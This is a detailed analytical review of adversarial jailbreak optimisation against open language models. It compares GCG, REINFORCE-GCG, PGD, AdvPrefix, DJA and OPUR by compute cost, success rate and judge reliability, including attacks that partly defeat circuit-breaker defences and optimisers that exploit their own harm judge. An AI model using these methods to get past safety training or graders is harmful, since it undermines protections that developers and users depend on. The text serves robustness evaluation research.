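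Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) used these formulas in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* to measure attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. An average step took $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs with GCG and $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ with REINFORCE-GCG. Processing one token takes about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs, so GCG's total corresponds to about 40 tokens for each of 512 candidates, or roughly a 20-token suffix plus a short target. The request before the suffix adds almost no compute, because the model can process it once and reuse the result for every candidate.

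By this count, a REINFORCE step takes 4.2 times as many operations as an ordinary one, whereas Geisler and colleagues found that it took 9.4 times as long. The two experiments used different models and requests, so the ratios needn't agree. They would differ even without that, because generation takes a lot of time but few operations. In the most demanding case on Llama 3 8B, the formula gives about $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs for selection and $5.8 \times 10^{12}$ for generation, so selection needs about 540 times as many operations, but it takes only 2.6 times as long.

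Generation is slow because, for each token, the GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory, about 16 GB here, and does very little arithmetic with them. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes generation as memory-bound, whereas processing known text is parallel and often limited by computing speed. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that generation with an 8B model used about 85% of the available memory bandwidth, while computing units could be partly idle. Generating many responses in one batch helps because they share each reading of the weights. Beyer and colleagues note that reducing FLOPs reduces time by a comparable amount only with such measures.

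Similar gaps appear in other kinds of network. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) used a newer GPU to repeat an older study of convolutional networks, which process images. Layers with equal FLOP counts still took different amounts of time to run, and the older study's formula for converting FLOPs into time generally underestimated the time taken. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is enough, because FLOP counts can fail to reflect slow operations, and speed depends on the implementation and hardware.

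Both measures also omit work done before the attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the operations of every model involved in an attack, including the judge, and points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would still register as zero FLOPs. Similarly, if a REINFORCE attack takes its seed from an earlier successful attack on a related model, its steps take no more time or compute than usual, but finding the seed may have taken hours of GPU time.

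### Robustness as a cost

An ASR gives no indication of how much work the attacks took. Several proposals from 2026 try to add this. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. They let an attack run for up to $\lambda$ steps and record two quantities: $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, the share of requests on which it has succeeded, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$, the average FLOPs spent per request. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. They summarise it by the compute needed for a 50% success rate:

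$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\big\}$$

The table shows some of their HarmBench results for GCG and for an attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates. One TFLOP is $10^{12}$ FLOPs.

| Target model | Attack | ASR within 10 steps | TFLOPs to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | GCG | 1.00 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | Templates | 1.00 | 9.2 |
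| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GCG | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 0.73 | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Templates | 0.99 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 0.94 | 22.8 |

On the Tulu model, the two attacks have the same ASR, but GCG needs more than six times the compute. On Qwen, GCG needs 20 times as much compute for the larger model as for the smaller one, but much of that increase comes from the model's size and not from its resistance to attack. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times the compute. A judge of fixed size also reads every response, so the compute for a whole step grows by less, perhaps fivefold. Beyer and colleagues correct for model size by dividing FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models.

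The judge has an even larger effect on the compute needed for the template attack. At typical lengths, an 8B judge processes about 2,000 tokens for every 250 the target generates. If the target is the same size, the judge accounts for almost 90% of the counted operations.

I trust the table's ratios more than its absolute numbers. For an 8B target, the paper's formula and shortest stated text lengths give about 200 TFLOPs for one GCG step, more than three times the 59.3 TFLOPs reported for reaching 50%. The GCG runs were also very short, at 10 steps with 128 candidates each, so these results are weak evidence about a standard run.

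*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the budget per success, which is the average budget per request divided by the ASR. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary GCG takes 11 minutes per request and succeeds on 35% of requests, or about 31 minutes per success. REINFORCE-GCG succeeds on 73% and takes between 30 and 151 minutes per success, depending on how long its steps take. At the average overhead of 9.4 times, it would take about 140 minutes.

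This reverses the conclusion drawn from the success-against-time curves because it counts all successes equally. That makes sense for an attacker who would accept a harmful response to any request on a list. But a developer who wants to know which requests a model can be made to answer also needs an attack that works on the difficult ones, and ordinary GCG mostly failed on those even with ten times as many steps.

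Other proposals count calls to the target model instead of operations. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that FLOPs are generally unavailable for closed models and that attacks with equal FLOPs may carry very different risks of detection. In its comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with five calls per attack, TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and Best-of-N, which tries random variations of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

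Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the value of a success according to the number of additional calls, $K$, out of a maximum $N$. A success counts as

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2$$

and a failure as zero. On Mistral 7B, PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, had an ASR of 31%, compared with 25% for PAP, a method that makes a single attempt. After the discount, PAIR had 24.8% and PAP still had 25%. But PAIR's score fell by exactly a fifth on all three target models, which is the maximum discount. The formula evidently treated every PAIR success as if it had used the whole budget, so the new ranking depends on the chosen penalty of 0.2 and not on how early the attack succeeded.

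Menon and Cheng justify the discount by noting that each call gives the deployed system another chance to detect the attack. This doesn't apply to GCG or PGD in the usual setting, because both run on the attacker's own copy of the model and the provider sees nothing until someone submits the finished prompt to a deployed system. For these attacks, computing time is a more relevant measure than the number of calls.

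*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a reusable jailbreak, based on the price of a query, how often attacks succeed and how many tests it takes to confirm that a jailbreak works reliably. For an attack on an open model, the main expense is renting a GPU. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, a 500-step run on Llama 3 8B costs about $0.54 per request with ordinary GCG and at most about $5.50 with REINFORCE-GCG.

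## What the extra cost bought in success rates

In their main experiment, Geisler and colleagues ran REINFORCE and single-target versions of GCG and PGD on all 200 standard HarmBench requests, with one trial per request. HarmBench's Llama 2 13B judge then evaluated 512 tokens of the target model's greedy response to the final prompt, four times as many as the attack itself had used. The REINFORCE versions ran for the same number of steps as the single-target versions, 500 for GCG and 5,000 for PGD, but took several times as much computing time.

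| Target model | GCG, single-target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, single-target | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

REINFORCE had the higher ASR in all ten comparisons. The smallest gain was five percentage points, with PGD on Llama 2 7B (44 successes instead of 34). The standard error of that difference is about four points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 38-point gain with GCG on Llama 3 8B.

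*Sockpuppetting* lists five published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B, all on the same set of requests, and they range from 23.7% to 88%. Comparing REINFORCE with a GCG figure from another paper would therefore mean little. The single-target baseline here looks sound, though, because its 0.32 on Llama 2 7B matches the 31.8% that Mazeika and colleagues measured on HarmBench.

Changing the optimiser can matter almost as much as changing the objective. With the same fixed target, PGD reached a success rate of 0.57 on Llama 3 8B and GCG reached 0.35. PGD could also choose more tokens, with 25 before the request and 25 after it, while GCG had a suffix of 20. But on Llama 2 7B, PGD did worse than GCG with either objective.

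Llama 2 7B is also the model on which REINFORCE eliminated the smallest share of single-target GCG's failures, 35% compared with 58% to 72% on the other four. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest why. In their single-target GCG attacks, Llama 2 refused outright 72% of the time, while the newer Gemma 2 9B refused only 4% of the time and mostly gave off-topic or unrealistic answers instead. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens doubled the success rate on Llama 2, from 13% to 26%, but changed it by less than four points on three newer models. So on Llama 2 the search often fails to get the model to agree at all, which a better objective can only partly fix. On the newer models the search usually gets past refusal, and the fixed target is the bigger obstacle.

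### A defence that almost always stopped the fixed target

Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and others developed in 2024. It trains a model to produce incoherent text when it encounters harmful content. Single-target GCG had an ASR of 0.02 against this model, or about 4 successes in 200. REINFORCE-GCG, with the usual affirmative response as its seed, reached 0.23.

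Starting the attack on the defended model from a better seed raised the ASR to 0.50, but only on the requests for which such a seed was available. For each request, the seed was the most harmful response that a successful attack had drawn from the undefended Llama 3 8B.

That selection makes the result look better because it leaves out the requests that had already resisted attack on the undefended model. The subset presumably comes from the REINFORCE attacks that succeeded 73% of the time, which would make it about 146 requests. Success on half of these would give an ASR of about 37% over all 200 requests, even if the attack failed on every excluded one. The better seed still raised the ASR on the subset by at least 18 percentage points, since the standard seed's 46 successes could make up at most 32% of it. The abstract by Geisler and colleagues reports an increase "from 2% to 50%", but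 the two figures come from different sets of requests.

Even an ASR of 0.23 changes the assessment of the defence, because a developer who had tested it only with single-target GCG would have concluded that it stops 98% of attacks. With Mazeika and colleagues' adversarially trained model, it was unclear whether a low ASR meant resistance to producing harmful output or only to producing one particular opening. For this defence, the REINFORCE attack shows that much of the apparent robustness was specific to the fixed target. Circuit breakers still provided protection, since the same attack succeeded 73% of the time without them.

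The ASRs on the defended model are less certain than the others. Geisler and colleagues note that the model's responses often start to stutter towards the end, and HarmBench's judge counts an attempt at the behaviour as a success even if the result would not work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that the incoherent text this defence produces may make judges less reliable.

### A fixed target fitted to the model

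AdvPrefix, Zhu and colleagues' method, keeps the single-target objective and looks for a better target. Language models without safety training write candidate openings for each request, with the target model guiding the wording so that it sounds natural to that model. The method then gives each opening $a$ a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = 20 \log h(a) + \log P(a \mid x_0)$$

It measures $h(a)$ by placing the opening at the start of the target model's response, sampling 25 continuations and having a judge determine what share are harmful. $P(a \mid x_0)$ is the probability of the opening under the initial prompt, before any optimisation. The first term favours openings that lead to harmful continuations, and the second favours openings that are easy to obtain. Because the first term has a weight of 20, doubling $h(a)$ counts for as much as making the opening $2^{20}$, or about a million, times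 more likely.

Zhu and colleagues tested these openings with GCG on 50 requests, averaging four runs and using a stricter standard of success than HarmBench's. The success rate rose from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 2 7B it rose only from 13.0% to 24.0%, which fits the idea that the target isn't the main obstacle for that model. They also tried an objective that adds up the probabilities of four openings, so that any one of them satisfies it. This raised the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 60% but made little difference on the other models.

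Geisler and colleagues' comparison of these openings, as fixed targets and as seeds, also covered the defended model:

| Objective | Opening | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target | Affirmative response | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Single-target | AdvPrefix | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| REINFORCE | Affirmative response | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| REINFORCE | AdvPrefix | 0.81 | 0.48 |

On the undefended model, the success rates of the fitted fixed target and REINFORCE with the standard seed differ by three percentage points, or about six requests, which could easily be due to chance. On the defended model, the single-target attack reached a success rate of only 0.14 with the same openings.

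This test is somewhat unfair to AdvPrefix, because Geisler and colleagues generated the openings for the undefended Llama 3 8B. Openings chosen by sampling from the defended model might have done better. REINFORCE still reached 0.48 from the same openings. Geisler and colleagues don't mark the 0.48 as coming from a subset, so it is stronger evidence than the 0.50 for the claim that REINFORCE can get past the defence about half the time.

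### A better target or a better estimator

On the undefended model, fitting the target's opening and switching to REINFORCE seem to fix mostly the same failures. Fitting the opening alone raises the success rate by 35 points and switching to REINFORCE alone raises it by 38, but doing both raises it by only 46. With circuit breakers, fitting the opening adds 12 points, switching to REINFORCE adds 21, and doing both adds 46, more than the sum of the separate gains.

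"Switching to REINFORCE" here means changing the whole attack, including how it selects prompts, so these numbers don't measure the effect of the gradient estimator alone.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the overlap. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, divide the REINFORCE gradient by the expected reward and obtain

$$\nabla_X \log \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_X \log P(y \mid X)\big], \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{P(y \mid X)\,R(y)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}$$

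The distribution $\pi$ is the model's distribution of responses to the current prompt, reweighted by how harmful each response is. In the earlier example with three responses, $\pi$ gives the refusal a probability of 0 and the partial and full answers 0.5 each. The scores of those two answers were 0.5 and 2.5, which average 1.5. This equals the exact gradient of 0.30 divided by the expected reward of 0.2.

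A single-target attack that drew a new target from $\pi$ at every step would therefore, on average, move in exactly the direction of the REINFORCE gradient. In this sense REINFORCE is a way of choosing targets, and AdvPrefix's targets are a good guess made once, before the attack begins. The guess should work well if the model's harmful responses stay similar as the prompt changes, and less well on a model whose harmful responses differ from the ones it was based on, as may have happened with circuit breakers. REINFORCE-GCG can replace its stored harmful response during the search, while an AdvPrefix target stays the same for all 500 steps.

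The identity is exact only at the current prompt, because $\pi$ changes whenever the prompt does. It also doesn't make harmful responses easier to find, because $\pi$ is the same ideal distribution that importance sampling would need.

### When the attack optimises for its own judge

Some of REINFORCE-GCG's successes may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes, because the same judge provided both the rewards and the final ASR. HarmBench's rules forbid this. Geisler and colleagues found that success rates changed little when they gave the judge 512 tokens instead of 128. The rate fell from 0.63 to 0.56 on Llama 2 7B and rose from 0.66 to 0.73 on Llama 3 8B. This shows that the attack still works on longer responses, but the test can't detect errors that the judge makes at both lengths.

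REINFORCE-PGD, with its separate Mistral judge for rewards, provides a better test. The single-target results are in brackets.

| Target model | Mistral judge, 128 tokens | Llama judge, 128 tokens | Llama judge, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.96 (0.66) | 0.70 (0.58) | 0.82 (0.56) |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.77 (0.54) | 0.84 (0.54) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.26 (0.20) | 0.24 (0.19) | 0.22 (0.17) |
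| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 (0.59) | 0.48 (0.55) | 0.69 (0.57) |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.97 (0.84) | 0.90 (0.80) | 0.94 (0.87) |

At equal length, changing the judge lowered REINFORCE-PGD's success rate on every model, most of all on Gemma 1.1 2B. Averaged over the five models, the rate fell by 13 points, compared with 3 points for single-target PGD. Two judges will disagree somewhat about any attack, and the single-target drop shows how much. The remaining 10 points or so are a rough estimate of how far REINFORCE had overfitted to the judge that supplied its rewards.

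On Llama 3 8B, as measured by the Llama judge, REINFORCE-PGD had a lower success rate than single-target PGD at 128 tokens (0.48 against 0.55) and a higher one only at 512 tokens. Averaged across the five models, REINFORCE raised the success rate by 18 points with the judge used in the attack and by 9 points with the Llama judge, both at 128 tokens. With the Llama judge at 512 tokens, the gain was 16 points.

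The recovery at 512 tokens suggests that the Mistral judge was at least partly right. It may label a response that has started in a harmful direction as harmful before the Llama judge does. Longer responses alone don't explain the recovery, because the single-target results barely changed between 128 and 512 tokens. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the disputed responses were harmful.

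The size of any overfitting for GCG is unknown. If it were also about 10 points, the gain would still be about 28 points on Llama 3 8B and 14 on Llama 2 7B. The overfitting could be larger, since GCG optimised for the same judge that later scored it. Geisler and colleagues read a random selection of successful attacks and saw no systematic problem, but one of the examples they print, a response to a request about pirating files, begins by advising the reader to choose legal content. They print only its first six lines, so the rest may be more harmful.

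The judge also makes mistakes on attacks that don't optimise for it. Zhu and colleagues compared the verdicts of HarmBench's judge with their own labels for single-target GCG responses. Its verdicts matched their labels 93.5% of the time on Llama 2 but 76% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, where it put the success rate at nearly 40% when the true rate was about 10%. It accepted incomplete and off-topic answers, which are the typical failures of a single-target attack on newer models. Such errors inflate the baseline and can make a better attack's gain look smaller. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, with GCG optimising the whole prompt, replacing HarmBench's judge with Zhu and colleagues' stricter one lowered the single-target success rate from 27.8% to 14.1% and the AdvPrefix rate from 82.2% to 79.5%.

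*A Coin Flip for Safety* calls what REINFORCE-GCG may do "explicit judge hacking" and offers some direct evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. It measured the chance that JailJudge, another automatic judge, scores a random response that humans labeled harmful above one they labeled harmless. This was 0.64 for responses to ordinary GCG and 0.48, no better than guessing, for responses to REINFORCE-GCG. The drop is consistent with REINFORCE finding responses that confuse judges. But humans labeled only responses that a different judge had already flagged, and some combinations of attack and model had as few as 105 labeled responses, so the gap is suggestive at best.

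### Newer models

The five models in the main experiment date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. Single-target GCG seems to have become weaker on later models. In *Sockpuppetting*, it did about as well on Llama 3.1 as the request without an attack, though an early-stopping rule may have lowered its success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* ran REINFORCE-GCG on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 32B, but to study judges rather than compare objectives. Beyer and colleagues included Gemma 3 1B in their work on repeated sampling. Nobody outside the companies that make closed models can run the attack on them, because it needs the weights.

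The most recent comparison of the two objectives, from October 2026, is by Xu and colleagues. They attacked agents (language models that can call tools) built on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, both released in 2024. The AgentHarm benchmark consists of openly harmful tasks. In InjecAgent, the agent reads data that contains malicious instructions, and in WebShop, altered shop pages are meant to steer it to the wrong product. The table gives success rates in percent and includes OPUR, Xu and colleagues' own method.

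| Agent's model | Test | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | OPUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AgentHarm | 37.5 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | InjecAgent | 30 | 47 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebShop | 0 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Ministral 8B | AgentHarm | 89.2 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| Ministral 8B | InjecAgent | 31 | 38 | 40 |
| Ministral 8B | WebShop | 6.7 | 6.7 | 36.7 |

REINFORCE-GCG beat ordinary GCG in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. The gains were at most 17 points, much smaller than on Llama 3 8B. The agents sampled their responses at random, so a metric based on greedy responses can't explain these gains, as it might have in the original results. The attacks also aimed for a particular tool call or product, which is easier to verify than whether a text is harmful.

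OPUR approximates $\pi$ by construction. It samples up to three responses per step, inserts the desired tool call where the model was already fairly likely to produce it, and uses the edited responses as targets. It had the highest success rate of the three attacks in every row, but much of its lead on Llama 3.1 8B depends on the number of samples. With one response per step, its rates on that model were 56.8% on AgentHarm, 46% on InjecAgent and 5% on WebShop, close to those of REINFORCE-GCG. Geisler and colleagues had found that extra random samples hardly helped once they accounted for the added compute, whereas Xu and colleagues did not hold compute equal.

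## Comparisons at equal compute

Most of these success rates come from runs with equal numbers of steps, which favours REINFORCE because each of its steps takes more compute. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on attack algorithms, instead benchmarks 33 published prompt optimisers at equal compute, with $10^{17}$ FLOPs each per target. REINFORCE-GCG came 31st and ordinary GCG eighth.

In this benchmark, the optimiser has to find a 15-token prompt that makes the model output an exact string of ten random tokens. There are no harmful requests and no judge. Random strings have no meaning for an optimiser to exploit, so the results should reflect how well it searches. The task is possible in principle because 15 tokens leave room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it.

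The score is the target's cross-entropy at the end of the run, so lower is better. *Claudini* defines it as a sum over the target's ten tokens, but the reported values must be averages per token. If they were sums, random perturbation's score of 16 would mean that it gives each random target token a probability of about 20%, which is not plausible.

| Target model | GCG | PGD | Random perturbation (Best-of-N) | REINFORCE-GCG |
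|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | 7.1 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.0 | 6.0 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 1.9 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| Average | 4.4 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 16.0 |

GCG's average of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% per target token, while REINFORCE-GCG's average corresponds to about one in nine million. A model that picked uniformly from Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would score 10.4, which is better than REINFORCE-GCG's 13.8. The gap between REINFORCE-GCG and random perturbation is smaller than the variation between targets, so the two are effectively tied.

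Single-target PGD did as well as GCG. *Claudini* also lists a REINFORCE version of PGD among its methods but gives no result for it.

### Why the reward almost never arrives

The version of REINFORCE-GCG in this benchmark differs considerably from Geisler and colleagues' attack. The benchmark has no harmful behaviour to judge, so the reward is the share of target tokens that a response matches. At each step, the attack draws 16 independent samples, whereas the original uses the seed, the greedy response, a single random sample and the stored best response. These samples affect only the gradient that proposes token swaps. The attack then picks the candidate with the lowest cross-entropy on the target, as ordinary GCG does.

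*Claudini* does not test why this version did so badly, but the design suggests an explanation. Sixteen samples of ten tokens give 160 chances of a match. Because the target tokens are random, each chance is 1 in 32,000 on average for a vocabulary of that size, whatever the model tends to write. If the chances are independent, the probability of any match in a step is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{32{,}000}\Big)^{160} \approx 0.5\%$$

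In the other 99.5% of steps, all 16 rewards are zero, so the leave-one-out gradient is also zero. Duplicate samples make a match even less likely. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the probability of a match falls to about 0.12%.

Even these figures are optimistic for most targets, because the few with common tokens raise the average. REINFORCE-GCG's final loss on Llama 2 corresponds to a probability of about one in 940,000 per token. At that rate, 160 chances per step would produce a match about once every 6,000 steps.

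Sampling uses too little compute to explain the result. If we assume 512 candidates per step and count only prompt and target tokens, the usual formulas give about 550 steps for ordinary GCG on a 7B model and about 500 for REINFORCE-GCG. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a match, a whole run would have two or three matches.

Geisler and colleagues never ran the plain estimator. The benchmark comes close to testing it, on a task where rewards are about as rare as they can be, and the result fits the $1/p$ law. Including the chosen responses would probably have prevented the failure. If the seed were the target string, it would have a reward of 1 and a large positive weight at every step, which is close to ordinary GCG.

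But the missing reward can't be the whole explanation, because an attack without a useful gradient can still improve by keeping the best candidate. REINFORCE-GCG chose candidates by the same quantity that the benchmark measures, yet RAILS, a random local search that uses no gradient, averaged 13.0, three points better.

GCG's shortlist may explain the difference. When the gradient is zero, every token in the vocabulary gets the same score, so the shortlist depends on how the code breaks ties. It could contain the same 256 tokens, less than 1% of the vocabulary, at almost every step, and swaps drawn from the whole vocabulary would do better than that.

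*Claudini* warns that a low rank in this benchmark does not show that a method is weak in its intended setting. The mismatch between the two settings is especially large for REINFORCE, whose advantage is that it can reward any harmful response, including ones the researcher didn't think of, while the benchmark counts only one string. The benchmark's score is also the same loss that single-target GCG minimises, so the usual complaint that this loss can fall without the attack getting stronger doesn't apply here.

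### Equal iterations on harmful requests

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* compares REINFORCE with other attacks and finds a very different ranking. The paper's own method, DJA, optimizes the prompt toward one response at a time, sampling it from the target model and replacing it as the attack proceeds. Each attack had up to 300 iterations per request. The table gives success rates in percent on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, the test set Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

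| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 27.5 |
| AdvPrefix | 25 | 33 | 21 | 37 | 29.0 |
| COLD-Attack | 35 | 51 | 13 | 89 | 47.0 |
| REINFORCE | 27 | 54 | 64 | 65 | 52.5 |
| I-GCG | 15 | 89 | 47 | 62 | 53.2 |
| DJA | 100 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98.8 |

REINFORCE's success rate on HarmBench averaged 48.3%. In the paper's text, DJA's success rate is given as 100% on both test sets, but its AdvBench results average 98.8%. GCG's average is given as 25.5%, but its four success rates average 27.5%.

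These results support *Claudini*'s warning. COLD-Attack, which optimises a relaxed prompt while trying to keep it fluent, came last of the 33 methods on random targets, two places below REINFORCE-GCG. On harmful requests, both methods clearly beat ordinary GCG on average. I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, still aims at a fixed response but words it differently, can change several tokens in one step, and starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request. With these changes, it matched REINFORCE's average.

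Beyer and colleagues count 4.2 times as many operations in a REINFORCE-GCG step as in an ordinary GCG step, so 300 REINFORCE-GCG steps take as much compute as about 1,260 GCG steps. REINFORCE's lead over GCG at equal iterations could therefore be smaller at equal compute.

DJA's compute is harder to compare. It samples at least 30 responses for every ten iterations, and GPT-4o scores each usable one in five calls. This sampling and scoring don't count towards the 300 iterations. However, DJA stops at its first success, while GCG ran for all 300 steps. On Llama 3 8B, DJA took 3.7 hours to finish the test set and GCG took 16.1. The paper gives no time for REINFORCE.

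The Llama 3 8B results conflict with earlier ones. REINFORCE succeeded 27% of the time and GCG 42%, whereas Geisler and colleagues had measured 73% for REINFORCE and 35% for GCG. With 100 requests per attack, a 15-point deficit is unlikely to be due to chance alone. AdvPrefix also did worse than GCG on this model, although both Zhu and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues had found that it helped a great deal. The new comparison used different requests, a different judge and fewer steps. Any of these could matter, but two reversals on the same model suggest that the baselines may not have performed as well as they can.

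### A scorer that guides and grades

GPT-4o's scores are used both to choose the responses that DJA follows and to judge whether an attack has succeeded. DJA is therefore optimised for the scorer that grades it, while baselines such as GCG get no feedback from that scorer. Its paper nevertheless presents grading every method with the same scorer as a guarantee of fairness. Geisler and colleagues' PGD attack lost about 10 points more than its single-target counterpart when the judge changed, so some of DJA's lead could disappear under an independent judge. The DJA paper reports that a manual spot check agreed with the scorer, but gives no rate of agreement.

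The threshold for success is also rather low. GPT-4o rates harmfulness ($H$), relevance ($R$), usefulness ($U$), absence of refusal ($A$) and coherence ($C$), each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if

$$0.4H + 0.15\,(R + U + A + C) \ge 0.6$$

A response with full marks for the last four qualities scores exactly 0.6 even if its harmfulness is zero, so a helpful, compliant and harmless answer could count as a success. The same rule applies to every attack, but DJA also uses these five qualities to choose its targets.

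DJA may also get more attempts than the baselines. An attack counts as successful if any response evaluated during the run passes, and DJA samples a new response for evaluation every ten iterations, up to 30 per request. The paper doesn't report how many responses were evaluated for each baseline. If it was only one, part of DJA's advantage comes from repeated sampling.

### One sampled target or a weighted set

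DJA leads REINFORCE by 46 points on AdvBench, but the two attacks differ in many ways, including how many responses they sample and how they adapt to difficult requests. The lead therefore doesn't show that targeting one response works better than weighing several. A fairer test would replace DJA's single target with a weighted set of responses and keep everything else the same.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* defines such a variant in its appendix. Among the responses that are harmful enough to qualify, it keeps the four with the highest scores. It converts these scores into advantages using Geisler and colleagues' formula for the weights, including the constant of 0.1. It then divides each advantage by the sum of their absolute values and uses the results to weight the four cross-entropies. If no advantage is positive, it goes back to the best response alone.

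The paper reports no results for this variant, so it doesn't show whether weighing several responses works better than following one. It also refers readers to this formula for the objective of its REINFORCE baseline, so it is unclear how closely the attack that averaged 52.5% follows the original.

Even if the variant had results, they would test only part of the REINFORCE objective, because the variant discards refusals before it computes any weights. In Geisler and colleagues' attack, the set of responses usually contains refusals at first, and these get negative weights. In the variant, scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7) give advantages of 0.30, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.05, or weights of about 0.43, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.07. All four weights are positive, so the attack tries to make each of these harmful responses more likely and no response less likely.

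Theory doesn't settle the question either. Xu and colleagues' identity shows that a single target, sampled in proportion to its probability times its reward, gives the REINFORCE direction on average. DJA chooses the highest-scoring response instead, so the identity doesn't strictly apply. Using four responses would make the direction less noisy, but their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so a prompt that makes one of them nearly certain must make the other three unlikely. With one target, the search can keep going in the same direction for several steps.

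The closest evidence comes from the two attacks that were tested with different numbers of targets. Xu and colleagues' OPUR did better with up to three responses per step than with one, but used more compute. Zhu and colleagues' objective with four openings helped on only one model.

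## Spending the budget on sampling instead of gradient steps

A standard GCG run uses nearly all of its compute to improve the prompt and less than 0.01% to generate the single response used to judge whether the attack succeeded. Beyer and colleagues asked whether this split makes sense, since a prompt that fails once may succeed on the tenth try.

They treat an attack as a way of spending a fixed budget $B$. The attack takes $T$ steps, and at step $t$ the attacker samples $n_t$ responses to the current prompt. Let $C^{\text{opt}}_t$ be the cost of improving the prompt at that step and $C^{\text{sample}}_{t,k}$ the cost of the $k$-th response. The attacker then has to solve

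$$\max_{T,\,n_1,\dots,n_T} S(T, n_1, \dots, n_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(C^{\text{opt}}_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} C^{\text{sample}}_{t,k}\Big) \le B$$

where $S$ is the harmfulness score of the worst response the attack obtains. An attack counts as successful if any of its responses scores above a threshold.

Ordinary GCG sets every $n_t$ to zero except the last, which is 1. Best-of-N instead samples one response to each of up to 10,000 randomly changed prompts, and making the changes takes almost no compute. REINFORCE-GCG generates about three responses per step, so a 250-step run produces about 750. It uses them only to guide the search, and the usual evaluation counts none of them.

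### The experiments and the main result

Beyer and colleagues tested GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves handwritten jailbreak templates with a genetic algorithm) and BEAST (which builds a suffix by beam search). The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, which its developers trained to refuse even after it has started to agree.

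They ran each attack in its usual form on the first 100 HarmBench requests, saved every intermediate prompt and sampled responses to all of them. This took more than five billion generated tokens, but it let them compare many ways of dividing the budget without rerunning the attacks. A separate judge, StrongREJECT, scored the responses from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for success. REINFORCE-GCG took its rewards from HarmBench's judge, so in this experiment it wasn't optimising for the judge that graded it.

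On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes as many operations as sampling 92 responses of 256 tokens, and one REINFORCE-GCG step takes as many as sampling 392. Beyer and colleagues describe the difference as up to two orders of magnitude, which is about right for GCG but too low for REINFORCE-GCG.

These ratios are based on operation counts, not running time. Sampling saves time only if the attacker generates many responses in one batch, because generating a 256-token response on its own takes longer than a GCG step.

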